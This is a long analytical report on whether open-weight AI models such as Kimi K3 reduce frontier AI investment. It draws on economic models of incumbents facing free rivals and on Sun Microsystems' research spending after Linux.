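# Free Operating Systems, Browsers and Generic Drugs as Precedents for the AI Race

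## What is the claim that free alternatives could calm the AI race?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable AI models. Each spends billions of dollars on the next model, partly because a rival might get there first. In this report, a company or state is racing when that possibility makes it spend more or move faster than it otherwise would. These companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the strongest of those now come from China.

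The claim is that free models could slow the AI race. If a downloadable model nearly matches an expensive one within months, the expensive model's developer earns less from it, and there is less reason to fund its successor.

Companies in other industries have faced free or very cheap rivals before. Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy, entered a market with commercial ones, as did Google's Android in phones. Firefox and Chromium, whose code anyone may reuse, entered the browser market, and generic drugs compete with branded medicines once legal protection runs out. There are at least partial records of how the established companies then spent their research money, and these are evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic might do.

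### Layers, complements and commodities

A layer is a part of a technology that other parts depend on. A capsule coffee machine is a layer because capsules are useless without it, much as applications are useless without an operating system. Capsules are also a complement to the machine, meaning that when machines get cheaper, more households own one and capsule sales go up.

Now suppose a dozen factories learn to make machines that brew equally well. Buyers choose the cheapest, whatever the brand, and the price falls towards the cost of making and delivering a machine. This process is called commoditization. The original manufacturer loses its rent, the profit it made above what it needed to keep supplying machines, while the capsule company gains. It might gain enough to justify hiring an engineer to design a good machine and giving the drawings to every factory for free.

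Technology companies with a strong position in one layer deliberately pay for free products in a neighboring layer, so that nobody can charge much there. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense". Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, funds open-weight models for this reason.

Open-source software, generic drugs and open-weight models become cheap for different reasons. Open-source developers publish their source code under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and since another copy costs almost nothing, the price can fall to zero. Most chemical drugs cost little to manufacture, but patents and other legal protections stop competitors from selling copies. Once those protections lapse, a generic maker only has to show regulators that its version acts in the body as the original does, which is far cheaper than discovering and testing a new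 drug.

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that open-weight developers post these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run or customize the model. Releasing the weights usually doesn't make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the recipe for its training data. Without that recipe, outsiders can use a model but can't retrace how its developer made it.

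An open-weight model still costs money to run. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, separates research, which costs the same whether a model brings in $100,000 or $100 million, from the computing needed to answer each request, which costs more as sales grow. Publishing the weights spares others only the research cost, so the price gap between open and closed models can be smaller than the word "free" suggests. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives average costs per task of $0.94 for Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But open weights put pressure on the markup over running costs, and that markup pays for research.

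### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Most observers thought K3 was some months behind the best closed models. On July 17, Dean Ball posted six observations about K3 on X. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI policy and had recently joined OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team, a move first reported in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

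The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Ball's post in full in *On Kimi K3*. The post's third point was that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist", and that it was odd to see self-described accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, cheering for them. Ball's reason was that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex", meaning capital expenditure, here mostly on chips and data centers.

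According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball argued that open models slow AI development, meaning the speed at which the best available capability improves. He thought they accelerate adoption about as much as closed models do. Many readers misunderstood him as claiming that free models slow the spread of AI. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that putting AI to use on real problems is also acceleration. That is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't refute the prediction about frontier investment.

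Ball had described the economics a month earlier, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted. Developers train frontier models at enormous cost and recoup much of it in the few months after release. Then the models fall behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. Some invented figures show why the length of that window matters. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and the model earns $300 million a month above its running costs until a free equivalent arrives, and nothing afterwards. With a five-month window the company clears $500 million. With a three-month window it loses $100 million, and an investor who expects three months will not pay for the run. (A company might also respond to a shorter window by hurrying the next model out, which is one reason the theory does not all point one way.)

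Ball also wrote in the post that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure because private companies could no longer profit from it. He called this a "dystopian hellscape".

Ball works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, and The Decoder and many others pointed out this financial interest. It is a good reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. Mowshowitz thought the post was entirely consistent with what Ball wrote before joining OpenAI.

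On July 23, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, published a reply, *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Stout (2026) agreed that parts of the model layer were becoming commodities but denied that this must deter investment. Stout's example was Linux, which reproduces many functions of Windows and macOS and became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing. Value moved to other layers, such as data, distribution and applications. Stout also argued that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capability. If customers switch, Stout considered that ordinary competition, because they have decided that the frontier is not worth its price.

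The dilemma omits a middle case, in which customers keep paying for the best model but for fewer months or at a lower markup. The frontier would then still be valuable, but the return on reaching it would be smaller. Ball's prediction also holds in the second half of the dilemma, because if customers switch, less money reaches the frontier, whatever one calls the process. Stout's Linux example describes where value went, but not what Microsoft or the makers of commercial Unix spent on their operating systems afterwards, which would be the evidence for or against Ball's prediction.

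Mowshowitz raised two further doubts. Open releases could push the frontier forward, because they let everybody build on everybody else's work. And although large companies sometimes pay for free infrastructure, as Google does with Android, Mowshowitz guessed that such arrangements could not support AI spending at its present level.

Meanwhile, the argument had become political. On July 22, as Stout recounts, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of making K3 by distilling an Anthropic model (training on its outputs), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Much of the industry answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. The letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control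 of their code. The signatories write that open-source software now supports most of the internet and gave generations of engineers "a shared foundation of knowledge". They use the same history to defend openness as a route to security and distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology.

This history is selective. The signatories describe what open source did for its users and for the companies that built on it, but not what happened to research at the companies it undercut. They say competition spurs innovation, but they also propose to judge American leadership by how widely AI spreads and "not by one frontier AI model". So one can accept nearly all of the letter and still think Ball is right about the frontier. Many signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, sell chips or cloud computing, which are complements to a cheap model. OpenAI also signed,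 a day late according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, so it is hard to read Ball's post as company policy. Anthropic did not sign, though it has stated that it does not advocate a ban on open-weight models as a category.

### A slowdown some people want

The disagreement is partly about values. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, agreed with Ball's claim in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He argued that closed laboratories will have less profit to reinvest, and that investors who expect lower long-run profits will put less into future funding rounds. Lambert expects both to delay the most transformative models. He considers the delay a net good because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves power less concentrated in a few AI laboratories. He expects the effect to be limited, with OpenAI and Anthropic remaining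 among the most valuable companies in the world.

By then, many people at the AI laboratories openly supported slowing frontier development. On July 28, as Willison recorded, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the same thing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. The engineer Jake Gold took them at their word and, in *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), asked Amodei to back a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold expected the large laboratories to capture any ordinary regulation, but thought this rule would slow them by taking away their protected position. The law would not cover models kept for internal use, so a company that valued the lead for its own sake could keep racing in private.

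Some people who fear the race don't trust the market to slow it. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves such models, wants governments to stop frontier development outright and sees no need to ban open weights to do so. Using open weights to slow the race also has a drawback, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

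### Four possible responses

Ball, Lambert and Gold all rely on a prediction about how incumbents behave, meaning companies that already earn money from a product when the free alternative arrives. An incumbent has four broad choices. The maker of the original coffee machine could stop designing better ones, or spend more on design to stay ahead of the copies. It could also move its engineers to grinders, or drop its own design, build on the free drawings and sell something extra.

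| Response | Spending on the contested layer | Total research budget | Likely effect on the race in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Falls | Falls | Slower |
| Raise | Rises | Usually rises | Faster |
| Redirect | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Slower here, perhaps faster elsewhere |
| Build on the free version | Falls, though some goes into the shared version | Any direction | One fewer independent competitor |

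Telling whether a company has cut its spending or redirected it requires both its spending on the contested layer and its total budget. Spending on the contested layer falls in either case, but the total stays the same if the company only moves the money elsewhere. Companies rarely publish the first figure. Their accounts usually give one research total for the whole firm, so researchers have to infer spending on a single operating system or browser from indirect signs such as staff numbers, release dates and what executives said at the time. The relevant spending is frontier investment, which is meant to improve on the best available product, and a company can shift money from it to maintenance or marketing without changing the total.

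Results need to be considered separately from spending, because a drug company can double its research budget and discover nothing, while a browser maker can shrink its team and still ship a better browser because outsiders improve the shared code. If spending was already falling before the free rival arrived, or also fell that year at companies with no such rival, the rival probably did not cause the drop. One company's cut is also weak evidence about the whole layer if someone else, such as a chip seller or a government, makes up the difference.

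Capex, Ball's own measure, has a similar problem because data centers both train new models and run existing ones for customers. Cheaper models may bring in many more customers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap models in the winter of 2024–25, skeptics predicted a glut of computing power, but demand rose instead, according to The Decoder. Capex could therefore keep rising while companies spend less on developing more advanced models, or fall while they spend more. A fair test of Ball's prediction would count spending on research and training separately from spending on the machines that serve customers.

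## What should a company do, in theory, when a free rival appears?

A company deciding whether to build a better model compares what it would earn with and without that model. A free rival lowers both, so it weakens the case for the better model only if income with that model falls further than income without it. Ball therefore can't infer lower investment from lost income alone.

Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2024) worked through this comparison in the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*

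### One closed company and one free model

Let f(x) be the value per day that a customer gets from a model that cost x to train. There is one closed company and n identical customers, and running costs are small enough to ignore. The best open model cost x to train, and the closed model cost y, which is larger. Customers can get f(x) for free, so the company can charge each of them at most f(y) − f(x) per day. At that price, its revenue over m days is nm(f(y) − f(x)). A better open model raises f(x), so revenue falls.

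If the company upgraded to a model that costs z, its revenue would be nm(f(z) − f(x)). That is nm(f(z) − f(y)) more than it earns now, and this gain doesn't depend on f(x). The open model reduces the company's revenue by the same amount whether or not it upgrades, so it doesn't affect the decision.

That changes if the company expects the open model to overtake its current model. Say the open model stays at x for k days and then improves to x′, which is better than y but not as good as z. Without the upgrade, the company earns nk(f(y) − f(x)) and then nothing. With it, the company earns nk(f(z) − f(x)) in the first k days and n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)) afterwards. So the gain from upgrading is nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)). After day k, customers pay only for the upgrade's improvement over the new open model, because they get the rest for free.

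Take one customer over 100 days. The open model is worth 10 a day, the closed model 14 and the planned upgrade 20.

| Free model | Income without upgrade | Income with upgrade | Gain from upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Worth 10 throughout | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Rises from 10 to 13 on day 40 | 220 | 820 | 600 |
| Rises from 10 to 17 on day 40 | 160 | 580 | 420 |
| Rises from 10 to 20 on day 40 | 160 | 400 | 240 |

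If the upgrade costs 500, the company should make it in the first three cases and drop it in the last two. The free model worth 13, which comes close to the company's current product without overtaking it, takes away almost half the company's income but doesn't change the decision. The decision also depends on when the free model arrives. If the one worth 17 arrived on day 80, the upgrade would gain 540 and be worth making. The break-even arrival date is about day 67. Ball's point about the length of the earning window applies here, but only once the free model is better than what the company already sells. If an AI company stopped improving its product, a free model would probably overtake it quickly.

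Taylor concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or don't affect it. Wei Dai, replying to the post, thought they could still give governments more reason to race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a 2026 paper, has a similar result for safety spending. Open-weight models change the alternatives that business customers have to buying from a developer, but the effect cancels out and the developer invests the same amount in safety.

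In Taylor's model, a free rival can never raise the gain from an upgrade. This result follows from the model's assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

### Customers who leave a few at a time

Taylor assumes that customers are identical, so they all stay until the free model overtakes the paid one and then leave at once. Real customers differ, and some will switch to a free product that is clearly worse. *The Impact of Open Source Software on the Strategic Choices of Firms* (Jaisingh, See-To and Tam, 2008) allows for these differences. In its model, a software company first decides how many programmers to hire and then sets its price, while volunteers and other firms' programmers improve a free alternative. The paper concludes that the company makes lower-quality software than it would without the free rival, and that its quality falls further as the free product gets better.

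The reason is that an improvement costs the same to make however many people buy it. Suppose each customer would pay $10 more for a new feature. The feature brings in $10,000 with 1,000 customers but only $6,000 with 600, while the programmers cost the same. So by taking customers, a free product can discourage investment long before it overtakes the paid one, which is a stronger result than Taylor's.

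The conclusion also seems fairly robust within the model. In the working-paper version, Jaisingh, See-To and Tam (2006) added network effects, where software becomes more useful as more people use it. They also let the company compete with the free project for programmers, and made it uncertain how much help the project would get. The conclusion held each time. However, they always assumed that demand changes linearly with price and quality, and that the free project doesn't react to what the company does.

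### Several closed companies

Jaisingh and colleagues found that the answer could reverse when there is a second closed seller. If the two closed products are quite different, each competes mainly with the free one, and both companies invest less as the free product improves, but if the two are close substitutes, both invest more. The researchers explain that the free product leaves a smaller market for the two companies to share, so each has to defend its part. Mathematically, investment rises if an improvement in one company's product lowers the other's best price by more than a certain amount.

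They predicted from this that Microsoft would invest less in its web server, IIS, as the free Apache server improved. They also predicted that Intuit and Microsoft would both invest more in their personal finance programs, Quicken and Money, as the free GNU Cash improved. They lacked the spending data to test either prediction.

The worked example shows another effect of a second closed company. If both companies sell models worth 14, they undercut each other until neither earns anything. If only one upgrades to a model worth 20, it can charge 6 a day, the difference in value between the two models, and gains 600. A free model worth 10 or 13 takes nothing from either company, because competition from the other closed model already sets the price. The free model matters only once it is better than the second-best closed model. In practice prices don't fall to zero, which Taylor attributed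 to differences between models, such as some being better at programming. A company with a specialty is closer to the single seller in the original economic model.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared competition with patenting by British companies and found an inverted U, with innovation rising at first and then falling as competition increased. In their theory, competition encourages innovation by companies that are level with each other, because they earn little while level and have a lot to gain from a lead, but discourages it in companies that are behind. This supports the idea that close rivals might respond to pressure by spending more. But a free product differs from tougher competition between sellers, because it goes on limiting what the winner can charge.

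More closed companies may also mean a faster race, whether or not anyone offers a free model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled laboratories competing for a commercial prize and found that each additional laboratory gave all the others more reason to hurry. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Gan lists reasons real releases fall short of this, such as delays and research that stays private. Open-weight models from outsiders fall even further short, because Moonshot's publication of K3 doesn't make Anthropic's or OpenAI's findings any more public.

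### A free rival that is also a company

The free product in these software models improves at a given rate. *Software Innovation and the Open Source threat* (Lambardi, 2009) instead models a company that can choose to make its product free. This company competes with a closed-source leader whose product is better. If it goes open source, it gives away its basic software, gets free development help from users, and earns money from extra tools or support. IBM did something similar in 2001. Its programming tool VisualAge was losing to Microsoft's Visual Studio, so it donated code worth $40 million to start the free Eclipse project.

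An open follower gives the leader two reasons to invest less and one reason to invest more. The leader earns less from basic software, so it has less to gain from improving that software. If users help the follower a lot, the follower also improves faster, and in Lambardi's model the leader responds by investing less. Lambardi notes that Bitzer and Schröder assume the opposite response and find that open-source entry can raise the incumbent's level of technology. Normally, when a leader improves its product, the follower cuts its price and wins back some customers, which reduces the leader's reward. A follower that already charges nothing cannot do this, which gives the leader more reason to invest.

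In Lambardi's model, a leader whose final lead in quality is g charges 1 + g/3 for the basic software against a paid rival and 1/2 + g/2 against a free one. At small leads, the free rival therefore forces a lower price, but each additional unit of quality raises that price by 1/2 instead of 1/3. If the follower's investment stays the same, these prices imply that once the lead is above 0.6, a small improvement earns the leader more from buyers of the basic software when the rival is free than when it is paid.

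When an open follower gets plenty of help, the leader invests less against it than it would against a closed one, whatever the initial gap. When the open follower gets little help, the leader invests less if the gap is small and more if the gap is large. Lambardi compares an open follower with a closed one, whereas Jaisingh and colleagues compare a free rival with none, so their results don't contradict each other.

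The threat of a free rival can reduce investment before the rival exists. A follower that is far behind has a good reason to go open source, and the leader may hold back its own product to prevent this. In one of Lambardi's examples, the leader does so when its initial advantage is between 0.947 and 1.481, and the two companies together then invest less than they would if the follower had gone open source. The leader slows down instead of racing, but the result is fragile because the leader must know quite precisely what would make the follower switch.

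### Cheaper research

The economic model leaves out one effect that Taylor listed, which is that an open AI model can make closed ones easier to train. In the example, the company drops an upgrade that costs 500 because it would gain only 420. If the free AI model contains methods that cut the cost to 400, the upgrade is worth making again, even though the free model also reduces the company's income.

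How often this happens depends on whether the savings reach the leaders or only the companies behind them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, projects that the cost of reaching the previous frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions, because developers can start from each new open model. It also projects that the computing used for frontier training will grow about 2.5 times a year. If these projections are right, companies that are catching up would save a lot, but the leader would save little. Cheaper imitation also makes it more likely that something will overtake the leader's present model, which in Taylor's model lowers the gain from an upgrade.

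Companies could also share the work. *Industry Equilibrium with Open-Source and Proprietary Firms* (Llanes and de Elejalde, 2012) models companies that choose between developing their main product alone and joining an open project. All of them earn money from something they sell alongside that product. A company in the open project benefits from the others' research, but it is also tempted to leave the research to them. When most of the benefit of each company's research goes to the whole group, this temptation is strong, and a few large closed companies survive alongside many small open ones. When companies keep most of the benefit of their own contribution, the open project invests more in total than a closed company would, and every company joins.

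The intermediate case is closer to what Ball fears. A closed company would invest more and make a better product than the open ones, but it would not win enough customers to pay for the extra research. So every company chooses to be open, and nobody makes the better product.

### Research paid for from current profits

So far, a company invests whenever an upgrade will earn more than it costs, which assumes it can get the money. Suppose the company in the example has only what its present model earns over the 100 days, and the next model costs 300. If the free model stays worth 10, the company earns 400 and can pay for the next model. If the free model rises to 17 on day 40, the company earns only 160 and can't, however much the next model would earn.

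The company can't pay for the upgrade in the third case either, where a free model that rises only to 13 leaves the gain from upgrading at 600 but reduces income to 220. So a company that depends on its own profits may have to cut research even if the free product never overtakes its own and the research is still worth doing. Taylor's cancellation doesn't help here, because it concerns the reason to invest, not the money available to do it.

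Investors could make up the difference, but they usually know less than the company about whether its research will work, so they may refuse or ask for a high return. They also can't easily tell from falling profits whether the next model is a good bet. Frontier AI companies spend a lot of investors' money, so much of this effect would come through investors' expectations, as Lambert argued about K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a related danger, that a company that depends heavily on the model layer may lose its margins before it has built up other advantages, such as distribution or proprietary data.

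A shortage of money does not always mean less research. Aghion and colleagues used the British patent data to test the prediction that companies may innovate more when they are under greater pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak. The pressure may make complacent managers work harder. I would not expect that to help much when a training run costs more than the company can raise.

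### A price that cannot rise with quality

Some products earn the same amount from each user however good they are. For instance, a company may give its browser away with an operating system and earn money elsewhere from the people who use it. Suppose each user brings in 4 a day this way. As long as the free rival is worth 10 to a user and the company's product is worth 14, the user stays, and the company earns 400 from that user over 100 days with or without the upgrade. The company should therefore not pay for the upgrade.

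Now suppose the free rival rises to 17 on day 40. Without the upgrade, the user leaves and the company earns 160. With it, the user stays and the company earns 400. The gain from upgrading has risen from 0 to 240, so an upgrade costing 200 is now worth making. This reverses Taylor's result, and the only change is that the price no longer depends on quality.

But the company only needs to stay a little ahead of the free product. A version worth 18 would keep the user just as well as one worth 20, and the company could wait until shortly before day 40 to release it. The free product may therefore prompt a burst of catching up but little frontier investment.

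### Can the seller survive at all?

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) examines whether a for-profit company can stay in a market with a free rival, using Windows and Linux as its example. In each period of the model, new buyers arrive and either pay for Windows or take Linux for free. Both systems become more valuable as they gain users, who report faults and attract application developers. Linux improves more from each user, so a Linux user counts s times as much as a Windows user, where s is greater than 1. Windows starts out more valuable.

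As in Taylor's model, Microsoft can charge only for the difference in value. But it can also set a very low price now to win more of the new buyers, which makes its product more valuable later. If each new group of buyers has size 1 and a share δ of past users drops away each period, Windows can hold at most 1/δ users in the long run. Windows can survive if this limit is above y₀, the lead in users at which buyers would value the two systems equally, counting each Linux user s times. For example, if a tenth of users drop away each period, y₀ has to be below ten groups of buyers, and if half do, it has to be below two.

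This condition does not depend on how fast Linux learns (s), because Microsoft can always set its price low enough that Linux gets few new users to learn from. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat used this result to question the common belief that open-source projects must win because so many people improve them.

Microsoft does have to plan ahead to survive. If it maximized its profit in each period separately, Linux would eventually replace it. Microsoft is also more likely to exit if it has fixed development costs, or if some buyers, such as government agencies, will use only Linux and Linux improves fast enough. The effect of fixed costs is a serious qualification for frontier AI models, which are expensive to develop.

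This doesn't show how much the seller would invest, because in the model Microsoft chooses only a price and Windows improves as people use it. In an earlier version, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003) said they left out deliberate spending on improvement because it was too complex to handle. Microsoft also earns less than it would as a monopolist, so a company could follow the model's strategy successfully and still have less money for research.

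### Conditions for cuts and for increases

A company is most likely to cut research spending when it expects the free product to overtake its current one soon and its planned upgrade would not stay ahead for long. A cut is also likely when customers are leaving steadily and no similar paid product is competing for those who remain. Rapid improvement of the free product by outsiders makes a cut more likely. A company that funds research from current sales may have to cut it even if the next upgrade is worth as much as before.

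A company is more likely to spend more on improving its product when it competes with other closed companies that sell close substitutes and they can still take customers from each other. A large existing lead also makes an increase more likely, particularly if the free rival gets little outside support, because that rival cannot respond to an improvement by cutting its price. Published research can have the same effect if it saves the leader more than the free product reduces the gain from improving. A company that had stopped improving a product because its price was fixed may start again once its users have an alternative.

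A company can be in both positions at once. Two closed laboratories with very similar models may each have a stronger reason to spend on their next model, while a free model takes away the profits that would have paid for it.

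## How did the makers of commercial Unix respond to Linux?

Researchers at AT&T began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T from selling computer products, so it licensed the source code to universities and a few computer makers, which adapted it to their own machines. In the 1980s Unix became the usual system on workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, and it later ran many large servers. Sun Microsystems called its version Solaris, IBM had AIX, Hewlett-Packard (HP) had HP-UX and Silicon Graphics (SGI) had IRIX. Linux does much the same job as these systems and costs nothing.

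### The Unix bundle

Unix companies made most of their money by selling machines. A typical Sun customer bought a server with Sun's own SPARC processor and Solaris already installed. Programs written for that combination needed some reworking before they would run on another company's computers, so the customer's next server was often a Sun as well. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) examined how Apple, IBM and Sun dealt with open-source software. It described Sun as a company that bundled average hardware with a better than average operating system, and charged more than its workstation rivals because of it. Customers paid for the advantages of Solaris through the price of Sun's hardware.

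This was a weak position, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a Unix server costs $20,000 and an equally fast Intel-based machine costs $5,000. Most of the $20,000 pays for the machine, so making the operating system free would not close much of the gap. Customers would accept the higher price only while the cheaper machine lacked a good operating system, and Linux supplied one.

Linus Torvalds started writing Linux in 1991 for his own PC, and by early 1993 anyone could download a working version. PCs used Intel or compatible processors, which were cheap because they sold in huge numbers. They were also gaining speed more quickly than Sun's. Microsoft's Windows NT ran on the same cheap machines, but a company that moved from Unix to Windows had to replace programs and retrain staff. Moving to Linux was easier because Linux followed the common programming interfaces (the commands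 through which a program uses the operating system) that the Unix companies had already agreed on.

### Sun's research budget

The figures below cover revenue and research spending for all of Sun Microsystems and come from its *Form 10-K* (2003, 2005 and 2009). Fiscal years end on June 30, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue | Net profit or loss |
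|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11,806 | 1,280 | 10.8% | 1,030 |
| 2000 | 15,721 | 1,630 | 10.4% | 1,854 |
| 2001 | 18,250 | 2,016 | 11.0% | 927 |
| 2002 | 12,496 | 1,832 | 14.7% | −587 |
| 2003 | 11,434 | 1,837 | 16.1% | −3,384 |
| 2004 | 11,185 | 1,926 | 17.2% | −388 |
| 2005 | 11,070 | 1,785 | 16.1% | −107 |
| 2006 | 13,068 | 2,046 | 15.7% | −864 |
| 2007 | 13,873 | 2,008 | 14.5% | 473 |
| 2008 | 13,880 | 1,834 | 13.2% | 403 |
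| 2009 | 11,449 | 1,648 | 14.4% | −2,234 |

The research figure covers processors, servers, storage and the Java programming language as well as Solaris. The jump in 2006 is partly artificial, because Sun had just bought two companies and begun counting employee stock options as a cost.

Sun's research spending fell by 4% in dollars from 2001 to 2004. It rose from 11.0% to 17.2% of revenue only because revenue fell by 39%, so the higher share does not show that Sun was spending more to stay ahead of Linux. Sun did protect research compared with its other costs, since it cut selling and administration by a quarter over the same period. But about 500 engineers lost their jobs in fiscal 2002, and Sun also saved money on consultants, travel and prototypes.

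Between the September quarters of 2002 and 2003, Sun's research spending rose 7% while its revenue fell 8%, but the increase only brought research spending back to about its 2001 level. In the 2002 quarter, Sun spent $437 million on research and had revenue of $2,747 million. A year later, according to Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-Q* (2003), it spent $467 million on research and had revenue of $2,536 million. Sun Microsystems (2002) had reported research spending of $473 million for the September 2001 quarter.

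Sun's research spending was still a deliberate choice. Silicon Republic's *Sun shows rise in margins as revenues are reduced* reported that Steve McGowan, Sun's finance chief, called research "the lifeblood of the company". In the 2003 annual report, management said it planned to raise research spending slightly and lower selling costs slightly, and it did both in fiscal 2004.

Sun lost money in every fiscal year from 2002 to 2006 but spent $9.4 billion on research over those five years. It could afford this, and could put off large cuts for years, because it ended each year with between $4.8 billion and $7.6 billion in cash and securities. Much of its large loss in 2003 came from writing down the value of companies it had bought, which used no cash, and its operations brought in about $1 billion that year. A legal settlement with Microsoft added $1.6 billion in fiscal 2004.

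A lack of money was only part of the reason for Sun's larger research cuts. In fiscal 2008 Sun made a profit but cut research spending by $174 million. That year it also spent $2.76 billion buying back its own shares and about $800 million in cash on MySQL, the company behind a widely used open-source database. After the financial crisis hit, revenue fell by 18% in fiscal 2009, research spending fell by another 10%, and Sun canceled its next-generation processor. Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-Q* (2009) gives research spending of $354 million for the September 2009 quarter, about 25% less than eight years earlier.

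### Linux, cheap processors or the dot-com crash?

Linux was already well known when Sun was growing fastest. Torvalds appeared on the cover of *Forbes* in July 1998, and Microsoft named Linux as a threat in a regulatory filing that September. Sun's revenue then rose 33% in fiscal 2000 and 16% in fiscal 2001, before falling 32% in a single year.

Sun's management blamed the sudden drop mainly on the recession, which began to hurt sales at the end of 2000. Telecommunications companies and banks cut technology spending, and many of the internet start-ups that had bought Sun servers went bankrupt. Customers changing operating systems one by one cannot explain such a sudden drop.

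Linux and cheap processors better explain why Sun did not recover. Its revenue from computer systems fell from $12.4 billion to $7.4 billion in fiscal 2002, then to $6.2 billion in 2003. At that point, management reported especially strong competition at the cheaper end of the range. Two years later, with the US economy growing again, Sun said demand was still shifting from its large data-center servers to entry-level ones, where Intel-compatible machines were strongest.

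Few customers seem to have wanted Linux without the cheap hardware it usually ran on. Outside programmers had adapted Linux to Sun's computers, with some help from Sun, but according to West, demand was so weak that Red Hat, a leading Linux distributor, stopped developing that version in November 2000. The cost of designing a processor for one company's machines was also a problem well before Linux threatened anyone's sales, since HP had agreed in 1994 to develop its next line of processors with Intel.

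Without Linux, Sun would still have had to compete with Windows on cheap machines, and Microsoft did win some Unix customers. But Linux probably made the losses faster and larger, because it gave Unix customers a cheap option that was still a kind of Unix. The recession gave them a reason to look for one. Sun's accounts don't show how much each of these factors contributed to its decline, so the whole decline can't be attributed to free software.

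### Sun gives Solaris away

Sun was slow to respond. West found a 1996 interview of more than 3,000 words in which Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, never mentioned Linux or open source. McNealy was worried about Microsoft, and Sun put most of its effort into Java, which let programs run on any operating system.

In December 2000 Sun published the Solaris source code, but under a license that required royalties from anyone who redistributed it commercially. The year before, Sun's chief scientist, Bill Joy, had said the company would not use the license that covers Linux because it was spending over a billion dollars a year on research and "I can't just throw it all on the street". West called Sun's strategy "partly open" and thought most users saw little value in such licenses, particularly when they could get fully open software.

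Sun also tried selling Linux. In 2000 it bought Cobalt Networks, a maker of small Linux servers. In 2002 it wrote off about $1.56 billion of the value it had recorded for the purchase, and it also announced its own Intel-based servers that could run either Linux or Solaris.

Sun's most ambitious response was Solaris 10, launched in November 2004. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Makes Blockbuster Solaris 10 Free of Charge For Commercial Use* (2004) put the investment at more than $500 million and 3,000 years of engineers' work, for over 600 new features. These included DTrace, which let administrators find out what was slowing down a running system, and Containers, which divided one server into several separate ones. Sun was clearly trying to build a better operating system than anyone else had, so this was frontier investment.

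Sun almost certainly spent the $500 million on Solaris 10 over several years, so comparing it with a one-year research budget of $1.9 billion, as Waters (2004) does in *Sun launches Solaris 10*, overstates Solaris's share of Sun's research at more than a quarter. If Sun spread the spending over fiscal 2002 to 2004, Solaris 10 cost about $170 million a year, or 9% of research spending. Sun could therefore have doubled or halved its work on Solaris without changing its total research spending much, which makes it hard to tell from the total whether Sun spent more on Solaris 10 than on earlier versions.

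Sun then gave Solaris 10 away, including for commercial use, and planned to earn money from support subscriptions. McNealy explained that "Zero cost means zero barrier to entry" (ITWeb, *Solaris 10 free of charge*, 2004). In January 2005 Sun announced that it would release about 10 million lines of the code under an open-source license (Galli, *Sun Touts Value of Solaris 10 Code Under New License*, 2005). The project, OpenSolaris, began that June.

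Most lawyers and programmers considered the license incompatible with the one for Linux, so Linux developers could not simply copy the code. Sun had created a second free Unix instead of joining Linux. Like the follower in Lambardi's model, it hoped for outside help. Sun was apparently now more worried about losing users than about losing control, which Joy had feared.

The free version of Solaris also ran on cheap machines, but it did not restore Sun's old income. Sun earned $6.5 billion from servers in fiscal 2007 and $6.3 billion in 2008, about half of what it had earned from computer systems in 2001. By then customers could run Solaris without buying a server from Sun, so its success no longer guaranteed hardware sales.

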